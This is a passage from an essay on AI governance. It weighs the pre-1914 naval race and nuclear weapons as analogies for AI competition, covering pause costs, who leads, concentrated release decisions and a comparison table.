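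The naval case for limits is weaker when applied to AI, because AI has more civilian uses than battleships did. A year without new battleships would have saved money with almost no loss to the public, while a year without new AI models would also mean giving up whatever those models could have done in medicine, education or ordinary business. CNAS contrasts nuclear and space technology, which had fairly specific goals, with AI, which can speed up changes in many fields at once.

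How much people would lose from a limit on AI depends on what it covers. If developers stopped training stronger models, people could still use the existing ones and find new uses for them. Graylin says that small models from Alibaba, which perform about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier, can run on an iPhone. People would therefore lose less from a pause at the frontier, but a government could do little to control the models they already have.

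AI's many uses also make it harder to say who is ahead. American companies have the strongest general models, but by Graylin's figures, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. Neither figure measures AI strength well, because many downloaded models are never put to use and a country can install robots that use little AI. Still, benchmark scores would leave out both kinds of use, much as a list of dreadnoughts left out submarines.

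Arbel and Tokson think an American lead in AI is valuable in the same way as a lead in any other industry, and that governments should weigh the costs and benefits of AI regulation as they do for medicines or cars. This is sensible for most of what AI does today. But it fits poorly with their statement that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", since no lead in the car industry could bring similar advantages. They answer that it would be reckless to use such a system before anyone can make it safe. That is a reason not to race, but it does not make the potential advantages comparable to those of leading in another industry.

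### The nuclear analogy

Nuclear weapons are a much better-known analogy for AI than the naval race. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks this comparison has won out over dozens of others. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". People who want to regulate AI also borrow from nuclear history. The UN secretary-general, for example, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

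Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy particularly useful for showing the danger of giving one person too much responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually help others harm millions of people. The naval race doesn't illustrate this danger, because Britain's cabinet and Parliament argued over every programme. But Gibbons also points out that the harm from AI comes later, when other people misuse a released model. She quotes two experts who say nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of such a capability, and the same is true of battleships.

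| Feature of AI competition | Naval race | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's rivals can already build the technology | Captures it | Misses the first four years, when only America had the bomb |
| New models quickly make old ones less valuable | Captures it | Mostly misses it, since an old bomb can still destroy a city |
| The technology could be catastrophic for everyone | Misses it | Captures it, though the bomb does not act by itself |
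| Developers can copy software cheaply | Misses it | Misses it, since a bomb also needs scarce material |
| Businesses and the public use it widely | Misses it | Captures a little of it, through nuclear power |

The nuclear analogy better explains shared danger, while the naval one better explains how a lead in production changes over time. Neither helps much with a technology that millions of people use and anyone with the right file can copy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear comparison as a basis for policy largely because AI has so many uses, an objection that also applies to the battleship comparison. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) instead draw a lesson from nuclear history, arguing that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international rules.

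The historian Adam Tooze distrusts most of these comparisons. He argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people tend to choose analogies with a comforting end, such as the nuclear arms race, which governments managed, and the Cold War, which the West won. The naval race is an exception, because four years of war followed it. But an American who identifies with Britain could still find it comforting if they considered only the years up to 1912.
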